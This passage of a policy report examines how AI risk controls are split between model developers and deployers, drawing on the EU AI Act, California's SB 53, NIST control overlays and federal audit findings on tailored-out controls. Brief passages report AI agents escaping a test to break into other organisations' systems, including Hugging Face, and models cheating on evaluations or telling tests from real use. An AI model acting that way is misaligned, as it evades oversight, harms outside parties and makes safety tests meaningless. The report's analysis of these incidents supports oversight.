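Under the profile's rule for dividing up the work, an organisation should also take on a task if it has enough information or ability to do something useful about the risk, or if it has much more of either than others in the chain. This works in easy cases, where the developer tests whether the model would help someone make biological weapons and the hospital checks the model against its own drug list. It is harder to decide who should review the records of what people ask, because the developer holds the records but the hospital knows which questions are normal for a doctor. Read literally, the rule assigns the review to both, which is wasteful but probably better than each assuming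 that the other is doing it.

The profile is voluntary, and Barrett and colleagues describe good practice for developers as still fairly undeveloped. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntarily. A few governments have started to turn such practices into law.

### Legal duties in the EU and California

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are broadly the most capable models, whose effects could spread across the EU. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to:

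- evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

These duties apply whether the model's customers are hospitals or banks. A developer can show that it meets them by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way.

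The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The developer writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks and what levels of risk it will accept. For each model, it must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. The developer tests the model, compares the results with the levels in its framework, and adds safeguards where the risk is too high. It should go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

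The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles that the chapter requires a developer to assign: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The developer must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. These roles are the nearest equivalent to the authorising official in a US agency, since somebody identifiable has to answer for the risk. But they are all inside the developer, so they don't determine who reads the records at the hospital.

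Developers have had these duties since August 2025. The Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand documents and get access to a model to evaluate it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

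So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about incidents in which their agents got into other organisations' systems, including the attack on Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. If it doesn't, it may miss the kind of harm that deployers are least able to prevent.

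The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a recall under these rules as of early December 2026. Its capacity is also limited, as the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It is therefore too early to tell whether the law makes models safer. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI are further behind, because legislators have postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

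California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also regulates developers but relies mainly on disclosure. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who raise concerns. It does not let the state demand access to a model or order a recall. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million.

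*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Both laws use computing power to decide which models to cover. Computing power is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model, but a developer that trains efficiently could build a very capable model that falls below the threshold.

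### Whether a developer can foresee enough

A developer unfamiliar with hospital wards and classrooms may set controls that are too loose for one and too strict for the other. A customer may also connect the model to equipment that the developer's testers never considered.

Barrett and colleagues reply that developers can do much of the work without knowing each use. They can look for the underlying risks and allow for tools, such as web access, that a later product might give the model. Developers already test in roughly this way. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, which are abilities rather than sectors.

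The reply is convincing for abilities like these. To find out whether a model could break into a well-designed network, AISI did not need to know which company an attacker would choose. The reply is weaker for mistakes that only someone in the setting would recognise, such as the omissions in the NOHARM study of medical advice. A developer could hire doctors to look for these, and probably should, but the right advice may also depend on the patient's history and on what the hospital can offer. Barrett and colleagues themselves say that their profile does not contain all the guidance a particular sector may need.

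Developers can also misjudge risks they do foresee. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Cotra adds that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safer or only better at the benchmark.

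It is much easier for a test to show that a model can do something dangerous than to show that it never will. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI's own agents were taking, not in a customer's unusual product, and the agents still got out. Even a hospital that buys from a careful developer has reason to limit which records the model can change and to have a person check its work.

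## The case for a common baseline with overlays

A third approach combines shared and sector-specific controls, because developers know the model while deployers know the setting. A shared layer sets test methods and minimum controls for every sector, and each sector adds its own thresholds and duties. NIST's baselines and overlays already work this way in cybersecurity, and standards bodies in the United States and Europe are trying to do something similar for AI.

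### Shared methods, sector thresholds

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue for using this approach in the standards that will support the EU's AI Act. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement, so the standard's contents matter a good deal.

The argument for a common baseline with overlays starts from the fact that AI is usually one component of a larger system. A tool that predicts when a machine will fail does little harm by itself. The risk depends on how operators read the prediction, how maintenance schedules change, and whether staff start to ignore the tool after false alarms. A general standard can require risk management, testing, documentation and human oversight for all AI tools, but it can't set one acceptable error rate, because a miss rate that is fine in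 content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports diagnosis.

Bisconti and Galisai would therefore put "hooks" in the general standard, where each sector can insert its own targets. The standard might define tests of how a model performs on unfamiliar data, how it fails under stress, and whether it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. A clinical profile could then set a minimum sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) for a given range of prevalence (how common the condition is). A rail profile could use the same tests with different thresholds, and the same laboratories could test models against both profiles.

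Prevalence matters because it changes how far staff can trust a warning:

share of warnings that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. In an emergency department where 200 of 1,000 patients have the condition, it flags 190 of them and 40 healthy patients, so 83% of its warnings are correct. In a screening programme where only 10 people in 1,000 have the condition, about 16% of its warnings are correct. The model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, but someone who knows the clinic has to decide whether they are good enough.

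Some sectors don't have a threshold yet. For instance, it isn't obvious how often an AI tutor can be wrong before a school should stop using it. In these cases, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm.

The shared layer can also settle technical questions that every sector would otherwise have to answer for itself. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so Bisconti and Galisai would have a second laboratory check that the measured properties stay within stated limits, without requiring identical outputs. They would also standardise what goes into logs, such as inputs, outputs, the model's version and any outside tools it used. Each sector could then add requirements where needed, since logs that suit a shop's chatbot may be useless in a police investigation.

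Two layers of rules usually mean two sets of authorities, one for the sector and one for digital technology. Bisconti and Galisai warn that each may assume the other is responsible for a particular control, as the hospital, the bank and the school each assumed someone else was reading the records. They recommend cross-training and cooperation, which would help, but someone still has to decide when the authorities disagree.

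The scheme fits finished products better than general-purpose models, because it begins with the provider declaring what the system is for. The model behind the hospital's drug assistant lacks the assistant's clear purpose, but its developer could still run the shared tests and publish the results for each sector to compare with its own thresholds.

### NIST's overlays for AI systems

The nearest American equivalent covers only security. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, or COSIS, applies the existing control catalogue to AI. The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), and NIST renamed it on 20 October 2026 to comply with an executive order on terminology. NIST proposes to cover five use cases:

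- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a large language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, for example to screen job applicants
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents that work together
- developing AI systems

The first four overlays depend on the type of system and the fifth on the organisation's role, so none is specific to a sector. The hospital's drug assistant, the bank's loan chatbot and the school's tutor would all come under the first. A health or education body that wanted its own thresholds would have to write another overlay.

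The developer overlay is the most relevant to controls on the model itself. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it would link the catalogue's controls to two NIST documents, one on secure development practices for generative AI and the other a draft on preventing misuse of powerful models. The draft goes beyond ordinary security, since a customer can misuse a model without breaking into anything. But NIST says this mapping depends on resources.

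As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have released a public draft of any overlay. It first aimed to publish one early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but by January 2026 it had moved the target to between April and June. When NIST updated the project page in October 2026, the newest overlay text there was still an annotated outline from January. That outline covers predictive AI, and the generative overlay that the hospital, the bank and the school need comes later in the series. NIST plans to finish all the volumes in 2027, if it has the resources.

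### What an overlay does to a control

The outline, which NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop, shows how the overlays would adapt a control such as AC-6, least privilege, which requires an organisation to give users and programs only the access they need. The outline keeps that requirement and adds advice for AI. Organisations should consider giving separate identities to the software that trains the model, the service that runs it and the agents that monitor it, and should limit each to particular data, model files and computers. The hospital might let its drug assistant read a patient's prescriptions but not change them.

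NIST also specifies some of the timing that RA-5, the control on vulnerability scanning, leaves open. An organisation should scan when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals it chooses according to risk. A health overlay could set those intervals for every hospital.

The outline covers eleven controls in this way, adding advice to all of them, suggesting a value for only one, and leaving the wording of every requirement unchanged. Six of the eleven are outside the moderate baseline, so an organisation that adopted the overlay would add them. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, expect security controls for AI to largely resemble those for other software, which would explain why the outline changes so little. Agencies that already use the catalogue can therefore extend what they have,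 although they can ignore advice more easily than a requirement.

Pillitteri and Vassilev also describe how an organisation would find gaps in its controls. It starts with a use case, assesses the risks, chooses controls and compares them with those it already has. For model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model so that it misbehaves, their list of possible controls includes checks that nobody has altered the software. When a hospital compares controls, it might discover that it runs these checks on its ordinary programs but not on the model's files.

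NIST's SA-11(2) requires the developer to identify threats and look for vulnerabilities. NIST assumes that the methods for doing this are consistent whether an organisation builds the system or buys it, which is a problem for anyone who buys a model. *SAFE-AI*, published by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, warns that most organisations will acquire models with little or no way of determining their risks. A hospital that relies on the developer's analysis may be unable to check it.

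### Harms that the security overlays leave out

NIST is designing the overlays to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Screening job applicants, one of the outline's two examples, shows what this leaves out. The overlay has controls for an attacker tampering with the model to favour certain applicants. But a model that learned to mark women down from an employer's past decisions can do so while working as its makers built it. The outline mentions bias as something that a configuration change might introduce, so an organisation might look for it after an update, but the outline sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable.

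The same goes for a wrong dose or a false lesson from a model that nobody has attacked.

NIST's other main project has similar limits. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, or IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), sets out security outcomes to aim for, while the overlays would supply the detailed controls. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend against attacks, and resisting attackers who use AI. The last of these applies even to a school that has never bought a model, because its staff still receive phishing emails.

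The profile is for any organisation, and its examples include restaurants that forecast demand and power grids that balance loads. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that AI can give confident but incorrect answers, but they limit the profile to cybersecurity. Their December 2025 text was a preliminary draft. In April, NIST (2026) began discussing changes for the next draft, and the renamed project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists three working sessions in April and May.

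A shared layer for AI would therefore need more than these two projects. The Berkeley profile for developers covers some of the missing harms, and the European standards that Bisconti and Galisai describe could also cover some.

### When overlays conflict

The hospital might end up with separate overlays for generative AI, agents, privacy and healthcare. NIST expects organisations to combine its AI overlays, but combined overlays can contradict each other. A healthcare overlay might require the hospital to keep every question and answer for years so that it can investigate deaths, while a privacy overlay requires it to delete patients' details after a month.

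US national security systems have a procedure for this. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), also called CNSSI 1253, comes from the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for such systems across the government. It works as follows:

1. The organisation answers the questions in each overlay to find out whether the overlay applies.
2. It applies every relevant overlay to the baseline.
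3. If one overlay adds a control that another removes, the authorising official and the senior privacy official resolve the conflict. They consult the owners of the system and its information, and whoever oversees risk for the whole organisation.
4. The organisation records the decision and the reasons in its security and privacy plans.

The stricter overlay doesn't automatically take precedence. In the hospital's case, the officials might keep the questions and answers but remove the patients' names, or keep full records only for prescriptions.

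This works because the officials have authority over the whole system, whereas nobody has authority over both the hospital and the school. If a healthcare overlay allows answers about lethal doses and an education overlay forbids them, each organisation can resolve the conflict by putting its own filter in its own product. That doesn't work for controls on the model itself, because a developer that removed toxicology from the training data to satisfy schools would also remove it for hospitals. In practice the developer would decide which overlay to follow, and the hospital might never learn that there had been a choice.

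### Rating a model by its most demanding use

NIST's high-water mark raises a similar problem. It gives a system the highest of its three ratings, but it is unclear whether a shared model should take the highest rating of any organisation that uses it.

Suppose the hospital rates integrity high because a patient could die if someone tampered with the model's advice on doses. The bank rates it moderate and the school low. All three hold personal details, so they rate confidentiality moderate.

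| Use | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: doctors ask about doses | Moderate | High | Moderate | High |
| Bank: customers ask about loans | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| School: pupils use a tutor | Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Shared model, by its most demanding use | Moderate | High | Moderate | High |

If each organisation rates only its own use, the bank and the school start from the moderate baseline and only the hospital starts from the high one. Nobody then has a reason to protect the model itself to the hospital's standard, although the hospital depends on it. Rating the model by its most demanding use fixes this:

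rating of shared model = highest overall rating among all its uses

But one hospital using the model is enough to put it in the high group. Suppose one use in 1,000 rates high, and a model has 5,000 separate uses. The chance that none of them rates high is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. Nearly every popular model would get the top rating, so the rating would no longer distinguish them.

CNSS avoids some of the excess by keeping the three ratings separate. The shared model would be rated moderate for confidentiality, high for integrity and moderate for availability, so the developer would need the strongest controls against tampering but not necessarily the most expensive arrangements for keeping the service running. CNSS also has the owners of information rate it, even when another organisation runs the system. By analogy, the hospital would tell the developer how serious a failure would be,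 so the developer wouldn't have to guess.

The high rating should apply only to what the organisations share. The school benefits from well-protected weights and carefully tested updates without doing anything. It does not need the hospital's rule that a doctor must confirm each dose, so it can choose its local controls according to its own rating.

Even for shared controls, the rule of matching the most demanding use works only if a stronger control leaves every user at least as well off. Better protection against theft generally meets that condition. A stricter filter may not, because it could suit a school but harm a hospital's patients, so no single setting is the "most demanding" for both. The rule also doesn't account for the number of uses. A model with thousands of moderate-risk uses would still be rated moderate, even if one faulty update could disrupt them all.

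NIST's draft approach doesn't yet deal with any of this. The January outline assumes that every AI system rates moderate and already has the moderate baseline in place. Moderate is too low for the hospital. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

### Dividing controls between developer and deployer

NIST's outline selects or proposes all six of the controls below, but it doesn't divide them between developers and deployers. One workable division, for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, would be:

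| Control | Who is responsible | What they would do | What a sector could set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Developer | Stop thieves from copying the weights | Probably nothing, as all sectors need this |
| SA-11(2), threat modelling and vulnerability analyses | Developer | Look for weaknesses in the model and share the findings with customers | How recent the findings must be |
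| AC-6, least privilege | Deployer | Limit the records and tools the model can reach | Which records it can change without a person's approval |
| SI-17, fail-safe procedures | Deployer | Switch to a safe alternative if the model fails | What counts as a failure, and how quickly staff must take over |
| CM-4, impact analyses | Both | The developer tests each update before release, and the deployer tests it in its own product | How much notice the developer must give |
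| AU-6, audit record review | Both | The developer looks for misuse across all its customers, and the deployer looks for anything abnormal in its own setting | How often to review, and what to report |

In the last two rows, each side has a different task, so either is less likely to leave the work to the other. The developer can notice when someone asks several customers' chatbots for parts of the same dangerous recipe, a pattern no single customer would see. The hospital can judge a single question better than the developer can, but only if its contract requires the developer to supply the records.

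If the hospital instead downloads a model with public weights, the first row no longer applies, and the hospital does all the record review and decides when to update.

Such a division also needs an owner to keep it current and settle disputes. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a report that calls on the United States to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as lead agency. The aim is to protect models and data centres from cyberthreats that could spread to others. CISA would be a sensible owner for the first row of the table, but a much less obvious choice for deciding how quickly a nurse should take over from a failed model.

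### Cost and over-control

A shared baseline should cost less than separate rules for each sector, as long as the sectors accept the same test results. Suppose a full evaluation of a model costs $1 million and the extra tests for one sector cost $100,000. Ten sectors that each commissioned both after a major update would spend $11 million in total, compared with $2 million if they shared the full evaluation.

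Frequent updates could still make this expensive. Bisconti and Galisai accept that repeating full evaluations can be prohibitively expensive. They want standards to specify what an organisation can monitor continuously, what it should test periodically, and which changes require a formal reassessment. For example, the hospital would need to run new tests if it allowed its chatbot to write prescriptions, but not if it only changed the chatbot's logo.

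The burden on small users is harder to justify. NIST's overlays rely on an organisation already having a cybersecurity programme, and a bakery that uses a chatbot to write adverts probably doesn't have one. If the shared layer required one, the bakery would either ignore the rule or give up the chatbot, and hardly anyone would be safer.

CNSS lets an organisation remove a control if the system doesn't face the risk that the control addresses, but not merely because the organisation lacks the money or staff. It also says organisations should look critically at controls that add needless complexity or long-term cost. The bakery can therefore drop most controls on health records because it holds no such records. A small clinic can't, however little money it has, so its best option may be a product that comes with those controls.

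NIST has a simpler way to avoid over-control. Its AI overlays are voluntary, so organisations can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. But without a required minimum, a deployer in a hurry can skip the controls it most needs.

If some controls are to be compulsory, it makes sense to start with developers, because there are far fewer of them than deployers and they can spread the cost across their customers. A developer that spends $50 million a year on protecting its weights, with 100,000 organisations as customers, spends $500 per customer. Deployers could have a short list of basic duties, with more for riskier uses. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, already includes a method for sorting AI uses into tiers by risk in its framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026). A bank could reasonably apply lighter controls to a tool that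 summarises meetings than to one that decides who gets a loan.

Small developers could fairly complain if they had to meet a hospital's standard for a model that only writes adverts. They could rate the model moderate and forbid high-risk uses in their terms of service, though a clinic that downloads a free model may never read them.

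## Whether controls removed by tailoring stay visible

Anyone can see why a bakery would leave out the controls on health records. NIST wants every removal to be that easy to check, which is why federal agencies must record their reasons in the system security plan. In practice a control can drop out of sight in three ways:

- The people who write the requirements assume that organisations will apply the control anyway, so they leave it off the list.
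- An organisation marks the control "not applicable" without giving a reason.
- An assessor leaves the control out of testing, and nobody records the omission.

Only the organisation that marks a control "not applicable" has formally removed it. But an authorising official who reads the test results will see no sign of a problem in any of the three cases.

### Controls that NIST expected contractors to meet unprompted

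Federal agencies share a lot of sensitive but unclassified material, such as technical drawings of military equipment, with companies and universities. The government calls this material controlled unclassified information, or CUI. NIST derived SP 800-171, a separate list of security requirements for organisations that receive CUI, from the moderate baseline.

NIST shortened the baseline by removing three groups of controls. The first were the federal government's responsibility. The second mainly protected availability, whereas SP 800-171 is about confidentiality. The third, which NIST labelled NFO for "nonfederal organisation", were "assumed to be routinely satisfied" by organisations outside government, according to NIST's original draft. That assumption was reasonable enough, since a company that makes fighter jet parts presumably already has a security policy, and requiring it to write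 one might seem unnecessary.

ComplianceForge, which sells compliance documents, counts 61 NFO controls in Revision 2 of SP 800-171, alongside 110 requirements on the main list. NIST put the NFO controls in an appendix with their label, and wrote in an earlier edition that its tailoring was "not an endorsement for the elimination" of the controls it left out. On paper, NIST had kept its promise, since anyone could look up which controls were removed and why.

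It was much less clear whether contractors had to act on the appendix. ComplianceForge considers the NFO controls compulsory for defence contractors. It notes that a contractor can comply with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' security, and still fall short of the full set. CMMC Info (2023) complained to NIST that its word for these controls, "expected", normally means likely rather than compulsory, and predicted that the ambiguity would lead to litigation.

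The paperwork also didn't show which controls tailoring had removed. University System of New Hampshire's *System Security Plan* (2024) is a template with boxes for marking each requirement as implemented, planned, or not applicable, and anyone who ticks "not applicable" must give a rationale. A contractor that drops the requirement on least privilege therefore has to explain why. But if a form covers only the 110 listed requirements, a contractor with no access control policy has nowhere to record that and doesn't have to explain it.

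NIST began revising SP 800-171 in 2022, after organisations had used it for about seven years, and asked users for comments. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the feedback indicated that organisations were not implementing certain NFO controls and that nobody was assessing them. These included some of the most basic controls, such as AC-1, which requires an access control policy, and its counterparts in the other families. NIST doesn't give the number of organisations or controls involved, so it is unclear how widely the assumption was wrong.

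A missing policy can matter even where the technical controls are in place. Suppose a contractor locks accounts after five failed logons but has never written the rule down. A new administrator, tired of calls from locked-out staff, raises the limit to fifty. Accounts still lock, but neither the administrator nor anyone who checks later has a document showing that the limit should be five.

Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations*, the third revision of SP 800-171, abolished the NFO category. This did not make all 61 controls compulsory. NIST turned some into requirements and moved others into groups that it leaves out for a different reason. AC-1 went both ways, because NIST now makes a decision about each part of a control:

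| What AC-1 asks for | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A written policy and procedures, which staff receive | Expected but not on the main list | Required, and for all the security requirements, not just access control |
| A policy that covers purpose, scope, roles and so on | Expected but not on the main list | Left out |
| A policy consistent with laws and regulations | Expected but not on the main list | Left out |
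| A named official in charge | Expected but not on the main list | Left out |
| Reviews at set intervals | Expected but not on the main list | Required |
| Reviews after particular events | Expected but not on the main list | Left out |

Under Revision 3, a contractor must have a policy, which an assessor can ask to see, but the contractor doesn't have to put a specific person in charge of it.

### Defence contractors still follow Revision 2

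More than two years after NIST published this correction, it does not apply to the contractors that handle the most sensitive work. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) reported that the Defense Department had committed to Revision 2 for the time being and would deal with Revision 3 in later rulemaking. A July 2026 memo from the department, now called the Department of War, again requires compliance with Revision 2 (*Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, 2026). AC-1 is therefore still in the appendix for these contractors.

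From 10 November 2026, many contractors would have needed a certificate from an independent assessor. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that the Pentagon suspended this requirement in July, after government research suggested it would drive many businesses out of defence work. The department's purchasing officials can ask for self-assessments instead. So a contractor now typically checks itself, using a list that omits the controls NIST once assumed were already in place.

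A task force has been reviewing the whole scheme. In October it outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have adopted Revision 3.

Civilian agencies may adopt Revision 3 before the Pentagon does. *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), a letter from a trade association, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, notes that officials have proposed Revision 3 for civilian contracts. A company with both civilian and Pentagon customers would then find that one list of requirements includes a written policy and the other does not, for the same type of information. The message has varied even within the Pentagon. *Securing Tomorrow, Today* (Watkins, 2025), a briefing for universities by an official at DARPA,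 the Pentagon's research agency, listed Revision 3 as the standard to meet. Training material from DARPA (2026) lists Revision 2 and notes that CMMC has not yet moved to Revision 3.

### "Not applicable" on a high-rated network

Contractors could at least consult an appendix. For the main network of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, the reasons for removing controls were missing altogether.

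In April 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) stopped renewing its systems' authorisations, because it planned to move everything to new data centres and would have had to authorise them again afterwards. It later scrapped that plan, and in 2016 it rushed through the overdue work in what it called an "Authorization Sprint". The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Security Assessment and Authorization* (2017) examined the results. The auditors focused on the main network because many of the agency's other major systems ran on it and inherited controls from it.

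The network had a high rating, but OPM had marked multiple controls "not applicable" in its security plan that NIST's guidelines call for in every high-rated system. The auditors don't say how many or which ones. They say the system's owner is less likely to put a control in place if it has this label, and an assessor would probably not test it. An unexplained label can therefore keep a control out of both the system and the test results.

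The testing also had problems. OPM hired an outside firm, gave it seven days to do the work, and supplied a security plan that was about a year out of date. The firm did not test the software on the servers or visit several of the buildings that housed the network's equipment. Of the 334 controls it tested, 202 (60%) were not satisfied or only partially satisfied.

OPM should then have put every unresolved weakness on a list of planned repairs, which US agencies call a plan of action and milestones. OPM could not produce this list during the audit, and the one it supplied afterwards contained only 15 of the firm's 66 findings.

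The 202 failures were visible for a while because someone had tested the controls and recorded the results. Nobody can say how the "not applicable" controls would have done if tested. The repair list, like the security plan, matters because a weakness that an assessor finds but the agency doesn't track is almost as easy to forget as one that nobody looked for.

OPM accepted all four of the auditors' recommendations but disputed some of the criticism. It argued that NIST provides baselines for system owners to tailor, so the controls are not specifically required until the owners have done so. It promised an updated plan with a clear rationale for each control that did not apply. It also said the controls had been hard to assess because it was merging two other systems into the network at the time.

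The auditors agreed that OPM had to tailor its controls and that the changing network made this difficult, but they did not accept that it could list controls as "not applicable" without the details to justify the label. The auditors seem right. OPM's argument would have been stronger if the network had still been waiting for approval, but an official who knew of problems with the paperwork had already authorised it to operate in September 2016, for one year instead of the usual three. The network was running with no stated reason for some of its missing controls.

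OPM had a stronger argument about the scope of testing. It said that the untested software belonged to other systems, which had their own assessments. The auditors agreed that such software could be left to those assessments, but found that this didn't explain every omission. OPM's own security and network-monitoring tools, for example, were not part of any other system. The assessment plan also postponed testing several data centres because time was short, and this shortcut appeared in the same list of exclusions as the software that was reasonably left out.

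OPM's chief information officer, Dave DeVries, also complained that the auditors had not seen all the documents, as FCW's *OPM's IT authorization process a 'material weakness,' IG says* (2017) reports. The auditors replied that OPM had sent several batches during and after their fieldwork. They were still waiting for current, valid copies of 51 of the 336 documents they expected for the 28 systems in the sprint.

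None of this shows that an attacker got in through a missing control. The auditors say that a system without a valid authorisation is not necessarily insecure, but it is more likely to have weaknesses that the agency doesn't know about.

### The follow-up in 2020

Three years later, the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Security Assessment and Authorization* (2020) found a better-run process with some of the same faults. The audit covered 15 systems, most of them from an inventory of 47. By then OPM had written adequate policies and templates, and 14 of the 15 systems had a current authorisation. The auditors no longer considered the process a significant deficiency, their term for a serious weakness in an agency's security programme.

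Yet they found at least one problem with the security assessment of every system. Some assessors had skipped multiple controls. Some assessment plans did not record which controls were out of scope, so a later reader couldn't tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight.

OPM was replacing the old network with five smaller systems, and the auditors looked at three of them. One held the agency's networking tools and had a high rating. Its assessor should have tested 345 controls but missed 44, or 13%. The assessor of another, which managed staff computers and similar devices, missed 84 controls from the moderate baseline. OPM had deliberately excluded controls that the whole agency shared, but this did not explain all the gaps. The security plans for both systems left out some controls that applied.

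OPM and the auditors disagreed about whether such errors could mislead anyone. OPM keeps a spreadsheet of each system's controls with its security plan, and the auditors found incomplete or missing entries in seven of the 15. OPM replied that authorising officials don't use the security plan to judge risk, because they get separate risk reports and repair lists. The auditors answered that assessors use the spreadsheet to decide what to test. If a control is missing from it, the assessor may not test the control, and the risk report the official reads will then contain no finding about it.

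### Other agencies, and removals that held up

Audits elsewhere suggest similar problems, though they give less detail about individual controls. At the Commerce Department, only 122 of 256 systems had a consolidated plan for their security assessment, according to FCW's *IG report points to weaknesses in the Commerce Department's infosec program* (2022). When asked about the missing steps, one bureau told the inspector general that it "preferred to plan as it goes". Without a plan, there is no statement of what the assessor was supposed to test, so omissions are hard to notice.

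NASA keeps its security plans in a central database, according to its Office of Inspector General. But the office found inaccurate and incomplete plans for six systems, ExecutiveGov reports.

The Department of Veterans Affairs lost controls before tailoring began, when it rated a system for patients' complaints and enquiries as low risk although staff could reach medical records through it. As a result, the system had fewer controls than it needed. Paubox's *Watchdog finds veteran communication system exposed medical records* summarises the inspector general's findings. This kind of error is especially hard to spot in a security plan, because an agency that starts from the low baseline has to account only for the controls in that baseline, not for those a higher rating would have added. If a developer rated a general-purpose AI model's risk too low, everyone who uses the model would have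 the same difficulty spotting the missing controls.

Other removals hold up well. AC-8 calls for a notice when people log on. NIST's version for contractors keeps the notice but drops the line telling users they are on a US government system, which would be false on a company's own computers. The OPM auditors accepted the exclusion of software that other assessments covered. They also found no problems with how OPM had described the three smaller systems replacing the old network or recorded their inherited controls. In each case, a reader can check the reason against a plain fact, such as who owns the computer or which assessment covers the software.

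Good tailoring is probably far more common than the audits suggest, because inspectors general report what went wrong and have no reason to report that an agency removed a control with proper justification.

### How often organisations remove controls wrongly

The figures above are easy to misread as error rates for tailoring, which they are not.

| Figure | What it counts | Why it is not a rate of wrongful removal |
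|---|---|---|
| 61 NFO controls | Controls that NIST left off the contractors' main list | Many contractors may have applied them anyway |
| 202 of 334 at OPM in 2017 | Tested controls that were not fully satisfied | These controls were still on the list |
| 44 of 345 at OPM in 2020 | Required controls that the assessor of one system missed | The controls may have been in place and working |
| 122 of 256 at Commerce | Systems with a consolidated assessment plan | It counts documents, not controls |

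To measure the rate, a reviewer would need to look at removed controls and decide which ones the organisation should have kept:

rate of wrongful removal = removed controls that a reviewer would restore / removed controls reviewed

None of these audits reports either number, and they cover only four agencies. OPM's auditors chose their 15 systems by judgement, not at random, so they warn that the results do not extend to the agency's other systems, let alone the rest of the government. The most detailed evidence is also old, and OPM may have fixed these problems since 2020, when all four of the 2017 recommendations were still open.

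A proper study could be fairly small. If reviewers took a random sample of 200 removed controls from across the government and judged that 20 should be restored, the true rate would probably be between about 7% and 15%. Writers of AI profiles could then see whether unexplained removals are common or confined to a few badly run offices. Until someone does this, the audits support the narrower claim that requiring agencies to give reasons does not by itself ensure that they do, even when the requirement is law and inspectors check for violations.

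### How the CUI overlay records each decision

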